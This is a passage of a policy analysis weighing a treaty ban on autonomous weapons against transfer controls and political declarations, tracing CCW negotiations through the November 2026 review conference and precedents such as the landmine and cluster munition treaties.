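HRW and IHRC take the Arms Trade Treaty as a model for drafting, because its first article states a general aim that guides how the rest is read, and later articles turn that aim into specific duties, such as assessing risk and taking steps to prevent diversion. The Arms Trade Treaty would also continue to govern sales of many weapons that the new treaty allowed. For example, a state could keep its own Harpies under meaningful human control and still sell them to a government that would not, and the coalition's list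 has no rule about whom a state may sell to.

### One drone and three countries

Suppose a state with a large arms industry builds a drone that finds people by their body heat and attacks them. It uses these drones in its own war and sells some to an ally. It refuses to sell any to a third country, whose engineers then build a cruder version from commercial parts.

Under transfer controls, the producer needs no licence to use its own drones. If it belongs to the Arms Trade Treaty, it must assess the sale to the ally and, as the legal commentary *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2021) sets out, issue a detailed authorisation before the drones leave. It could refuse an ally with a record of war crimes, but it is unlikely to find an overriding risk in selling an ordinary ally a weapon that its own army uses and its own lawyers consider legal. Its refusal to the third country works as intended by delaying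 that country and probably leaving it with a worse drone. But once that country can build the drone itself, the producer's licensing office has no control over it.

If all three countries had joined the coalition's treaty, it would have barred the producer from developing, making or using the drone, because the drone targets people. It would also have barred the ally from using the drone and the third country from building its own. The treaty would not restrict trade in cameras and motors unless someone turned them into a weapon. If the third country had stayed outside, it could build its drone under either system, though a treaty with a transfer clause would stop members from supplying it. If the producer had stayed outside, the treaty would not bind it, and the coalition's answer depends on how much a ban influences states that never join.

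Real transfer controls have failed in both of the ways this example suggests. Turkish Kargu-2 drones reached Libya while it was under a complete UN arms embargo and, according to a UN report that Russell cites, hunted down retreating fighters there in 2020. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* notes that it is unclear whether the drones were operating autonomously. Either way, weapons capable of operating autonomously had got past the strictest kind of transfer control. But the embargo failed because states did not enforce it, and a ban could fail for the same reason.

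According to GIGA (2026), a German research institute, Iran built up its drone programme despite decades of sanctions and export controls by buying civilian components and sending scientists to Western universities. It therefore did not need to import finished weapons. GIGA classes Iran's Shahed-136 as a weapon with a human in the loop, so this is evidence about drones in general. It probably applies to autonomous drones too, because the extra technology they need is mostly software, which is easier to copy than an engine.

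### Checking a ban on weapons made from ordinary parts

Dual-use technology would also make the coalition's treaty hard to verify. If customs officers cannot tell a weapon's camera from a delivery drone's, arms inspectors cannot either. GIGA wants a binding treaty with verification but says the methods used for the chemical weapons treaty do not suit autonomous weapons. Those methods rely on special materials and on production sites that inspectors can monitor, while programmers can write targeting software anywhere and send it across a border in seconds. Trager doubts that some states would ever accept inspections intrusive enough to guarantee compliance.

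HRW and IHRC also rely on the chemical weapons treaty to answer a different objection, some governments' fear that a ban would hold back civilian robotics. The chemical treaty avoided a similar problem because it covers only toxic chemicals and equipment meant for use as weapons, and its preamble promotes free trade in chemicals for other purposes. The laser protocol did not stop surgeons from using lasers on eyes, or armies from using them against equipment. These precedents are a good answer to the fear about research, but they do not show how anyone would check compliance. The campaign's definition makes checking harder because it depends on how a system is set, which a user can change after an inspection. Its 2025 brief says that autonomous weapons are not a "class" like landmines or drones but any system that "is set to function in this way".

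The coalition's other reply is that a treaty would create stigma. In a statement reported by Common Dreams (2022), Docherty said a treaty would help avoid proliferation "by stigmatizing the removal of human control". *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* adds that a clear prohibition can influence armed groups and states that have not joined. If this is right, a treaty could discourage companies from selling such weapons and engineers from designing them, even where there are no inspections.

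The best support for this comes from Trager, who prefers non-proliferation. The biological weapons treaty has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it massively. But Trager thinks that it and the chemical weapons treaty have probably made these weapons much less important in world affairs. He noted in 2022 that Syria was the only state that had recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. He also thinks states gave these weapons up because their armies had others they thought more effective, which limits the comparison with autonomous weapons.

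Cluster munitions are a closer parallel, because some armies still value them. In 2021 HRW reported that the United States, which had not joined the treaty banning them, had carried out only one cluster strike since states adopted it in 2008. Russia and Ukraine, which have not joined either, have since used the weapons openly. Uppsala University (2026) maintains that the treaty still damages the reputation of countries that use them, but this did not stop Russia and Ukraine, whose armies thought they needed the weapons.

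Negotiators could make a ban easier to check by basing it on a weapon's physical properties. In late 2019 a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, including Russell, met at the home of the physicist Max Tegmark. They considered banning only anti-personnel systems below a certain weight and explosive charge. Their precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed exploding projectiles under 400 grams. An inspector can weigh a drone, and such a ban would let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft.

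Russell considers this better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill, manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller weapons, and a black market would probably develop. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. The coalition's proposed ban on targeting people is also morally simple, but an inspector would have to examine the software to check compliance.

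Supporters of a ban may need transfer controls too. Writing for the World Economic Forum, Russell (2022) saw no practical way to stop the code from spreading and called on states to prevent armed groups from converting civilian products into weapons in very large numbers. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Need to be Regulated*, a summary of the non-proliferation proposal by the AI policy research centre GovAI, says that states could combine such a regime with a prohibition. The coalition could accept controls that keep these weapons from armed groups, but not Trager's plan to let a few powers stockpile them, because it would be hard to stigmatise a weapon that the strongest armies were allowed to keep.

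## Why they reject political declarations, and whether a treaty can work without the major powers

Political declarations are the remaining alternative to a treaty. The best known is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US government announced on 16 February 2023 at a summit on military AI in The Hague. The Dutch hosts issued a "call to action" the same day.

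### The declaration and the summits

The US declaration covers all military uses of AI, not only weapons. Governments that endorse it agree to review new weapons under existing law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their service life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed this when it revised the text in November 2023. By the end of 2024, nearly 60 governments had endorsed the declaration, including most NATO members but not Russia, China or India.

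The Dutch call to action was vaguer. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, joined it and agreed on the need for national strategies on military AI and for sharing what they learned. A follow-up summit in Seoul in 2024 ended with a "Blueprint for Action", which China did not endorse. At the next, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments attending endorsed the outcome, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

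The sponsors argue that governments that would refuse a treaty may still accept good practice. A government can endorse a declaration within weeks, without a vote in parliament and without giving up any weapons. If its army then tests its systems properly and trains its operators, fewer civilians may die, even if the promise is not legally binding. Practices that allied armies share can also become law later. HRW and IHRC concede part of this argument in *An Agenda for Action* (2022), where they accept that non-binding documents might help to standardise what armies do.

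But the case depends on the reluctant powers joining, and their record of doing so is poor. Russia has endorsed none of these texts, China endorsed only the one from the first summit, and by 2026 even the United States would not endorse a document much like the one it had written.

### The view that existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and India maintain that existing international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, because its rules apply to every weapon, including those invented later. On this view, a treaty would add definitions that soon become outdated, and might deny armies weapons that spare civilians. At the July 2022 talks in Geneva, all three governments argued that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties. Russia added that machines cannot panic, and Cuba replied that panic may be a good thing in a human being.

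The US government has since held to this position. It largely prefers each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

HRW and IHRC replied in *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* that a treaty is needed to clarify and strengthen the existing rules. Clarity is needed because governments could disagree about whether existing law permits the heat-seeking drone. But the coalition's proposed ban on weapons that target people would be new law, so clarifying the existing rules would not be enough to create it.

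### What the coalition has against declarations

The coalition's first complaint is that the US declaration prohibits nothing. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) points out that the declaration does not rule out systems that people cannot meaningfully control or systems that target people, and identifies no limits on where, for how long or with how much force a weapon may operate. The campaign also called the declaration a step back from the US government's own position. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had jointly proposed in writing at the Geneva talks that states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

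That comparison is more damaging than the general complaint because it relies on a standard the US government had already accepted. But the retreat may have been smaller than it sounds. A US-led proposal by six states in 2022 was probably an earlier version of the same one, and Human Rights Watch describes it as "principles and best practices" that fell short of a binding instrument.

The second complaint is that a government can break a declaration without breaking the law. Before the A Coruña summit, Stop Killer Robots (2026) dismissed the "unenforceable guidelines" it expected and noted that neither earlier summit had even recommended new legal safeguards. A treaty is not self-enforcing either, but parliaments usually have to approve it and often make violating it a crime, so an officer or a manufacturer may be prosecuted at home even if no foreign inspectors check compliance.

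The coalition also fears that declarations displace negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's March 2023 *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*, Mary Wareham said voluntary measures may appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to appear to be "doing something". She feared that the US and Dutch texts could encourage more investment in the weapons.

There is little sign that this displacement has happened. Austria and Ireland endorsed the US declaration and went on to help lead the push for a treaty. When the declaration appeared, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 80 states in favour of negotiating new rules. By August 2026 it counted 130 in favour of a legally binding instrument (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026). The governments that still oppose a treaty would probably have opposed it without a declaration to point to. Negotiations have been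 held up by the way the CCW takes decisions.

### How one government can stop the talks

A UN legal opinion from 2005 defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", so a single member can block what all the others want. *An Agenda for Action* describes how Russia used this rule in March 2022, when it refused to adopt the agenda for a five-day meeting in Geneva, ostensibly because sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine kept its delegates from travelling there. The dispute took up two days, and delegates spent the other three in closed informal sessions.

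HRW and IHRC argue that consensus, though it gives every state the same veto, favours the powerful in practice because a small state that blocks an agreement risks alienating allies it needs. They concluded in 2022 that the CCW was no longer a viable forum and that supporters of a treaty should negotiate one elsewhere.

Four years later the coalition was again asking for a CCW protocol. By then the group of experts had produced a text, and 76 states wanted to move to negotiations, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, more than half of the convention's members.

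### The review conference of November 2026

On 22 October 2026 a group of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Under their plan, an expert group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and report a draft protocol by the end of that year. During the conference the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

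When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda, as it had at the March 2022 meeting, this time over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates worked informally for the whole week. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, described this in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, followed the drafting. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), he writes that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

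At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Some of this account comes from corridor talk, including a report that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. But the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed the dispute over the verb to the news agency AFP, whose report The New Indian Express published as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

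The members will therefore "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and they have not decided whether it will be binding. The verb matters less than the night's bargaining suggests, because a mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later that process produced one. But that mandate specified a convention from the start, while the Geneva mandate specifies only "an instrument". Because the members decide by consensus, any of them can still prevent it from becoming a binding protocol.

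ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might view it less favourably. Stop Killer Robots said the "watered-down mandate" set no clear path towards a legally binding instrument. Verity Coyle, HRW's deputy arms director, called it "disappointing" and said the technology was advancing rapidly. The campaign had declared in August that it would accept nothing less than negotiations, and by that measure the conference failed. Thöni was more hopeful, telling AFP that the talks should establish which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can regulate. That would partly preserve the coalition's two-part structure, but without any promise of rules beyond existing law.

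### Ways around the veto

HRW and IHRC had already described the alternatives in *An Agenda for Action*. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it on their own, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions, or ask the General Assembly to convene a conference, as it did for nuclear weapons. In all three cases, states acted after a consensus forum had failed to produce the result they wanted, and they agreed to allow substantive decisions by a two-thirds majority.

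| Treaty | Talks that had failed | Negotiations | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | CCW review conference that opened in 1995 | October 1996 to September 1997 | Without using the voting rule; 121 states signed that December |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | CCW review conference of 2006 | February 2007 to May 2008 | By acclamation, with 107 states taking part |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Non-proliferation review conference of 2015 | March to July 2017, after 123 states voted to begin | 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention |

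These processes were quick partly because the participants already agreed on the aim. States had to endorse a declaration in favour of a ban before they could take full part in the landmine and cluster munition negotiations. Human Rights Watch regards this requirement as a strength because opponents could not weaken the text during the negotiations. The requirement also makes the speed of these processes a poor guide to how fast states could reach agreement if the United States or Russia took part.

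Supporters of a treaty could also stay within the CCW. Under article 8 of the convention, any member may propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority agrees, the UN secretary-general must convene a conference open to all states. The campaign puts the threshold at 65 members, and 70 had already called for negotiations. Using article 8 would prevent opponents from blocking the start of negotiations, but they might still be able to block a protocol's adoption. The article requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could claim that the same rule applies.

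No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In December 2024 it passed a resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The resolution set up informal talks in New York. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the talks because states outside the CCW could join and no state could block them by abusing the consensus rule. The United States voted no in 2025. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

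None of these resolutions began treaty negotiations, and support falls as the commitment grows. About 160 states vote for the resolutions, 130 say they want a binding instrument, and 76 had said by September 2026 that they were ready to negotiate one. Even 76 would be enough for an independent process, since only 46 states endorsed the declaration that started the cluster munition talks. Rauf expects supporters to wait and see what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028 before deciding whether to leave it.

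### A treaty without the major powers

A majority of states can adopt a treaty, but they cannot make the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel join it. Critics of this approach argue that such a treaty would bind only countries that were never going to build these weapons and leave the most advanced programmes unrestricted.

The members would give up more than this suggests. France, Germany and Italy have large arms industries, and all three signed the October call for negotiations. According to HRW and IHRC, the cluster munition talks included more than half of the countries with stockpiles and two-thirds of the producers and users. But the October call was for talks in a forum that includes the United States and Russia, and it is uncertain how many of the 50 would negotiate without them.

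The coalition relies on stigma to influence countries that stay out of a treaty. But most of the figures HRW and IHRC give for earlier treaties describe members. Parties to the cluster munition treaty had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stockpiles by 2022, and there were no reports that any of them had used the weapon since 2008. Parties to the landmine treaty had destroyed more than 55 million mines. No declaration on military AI has achieved anything comparable. HRW and IHRC's only claim about non-members is that many of the 47 with cluster munitions are phasing them out.

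The major powers' record since then is less encouraging. The United States had almost stopped using cluster munitions, but it has supplied them to Ukraine since 2023, and it agreed to send antipersonnel mines in 2024. Stigma may have contributed to its earlier restraint, but it was also fighting insurgents at the time, against whom such weapons were of limited use. The nuclear ban has had even less effect on states that haven't joined it. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since, and none has given up its arsenal.

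In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the cluster munition treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. ThePrint links the landmine withdrawals to Russian threats. All five countries border Russia, which never joined either treaty and has used both weapons in Ukraine. These withdrawals are the critics' best evidence that a treaty needs the major powers, because members left when they expected war with a neighbour that the ban did not bind.

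The coalition can answer that more than 150 countries remain in the landmine treaty, and that leaving it was harder than dropping a political promise. The five governments had to give six months' notice and defend the decision in public. A country that is at war when the notice runs out stays bound, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty, which the treaty does not provide for. By contrast, the United States needed no notice to stop endorsing the summit texts.

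Autonomous weapons are likely to put more strain on a treaty than landmines did. Deen quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. Both armies there jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so both have a strong reason to let drones finish attacks on their own. Poland or Finland would find it hard to renounce such a weapon while Russia kept it.

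Negotiators could make joining easier by letting members respond in kind to an enemy that used banned weapons first. Many states attached that condition when they joined the 1925 protocol against poison gas. Such an exception would suit a treaty based on military risk, but it would be awkward for the coalition, which holds that, whatever the enemy does, a machine should not select a person to kill.
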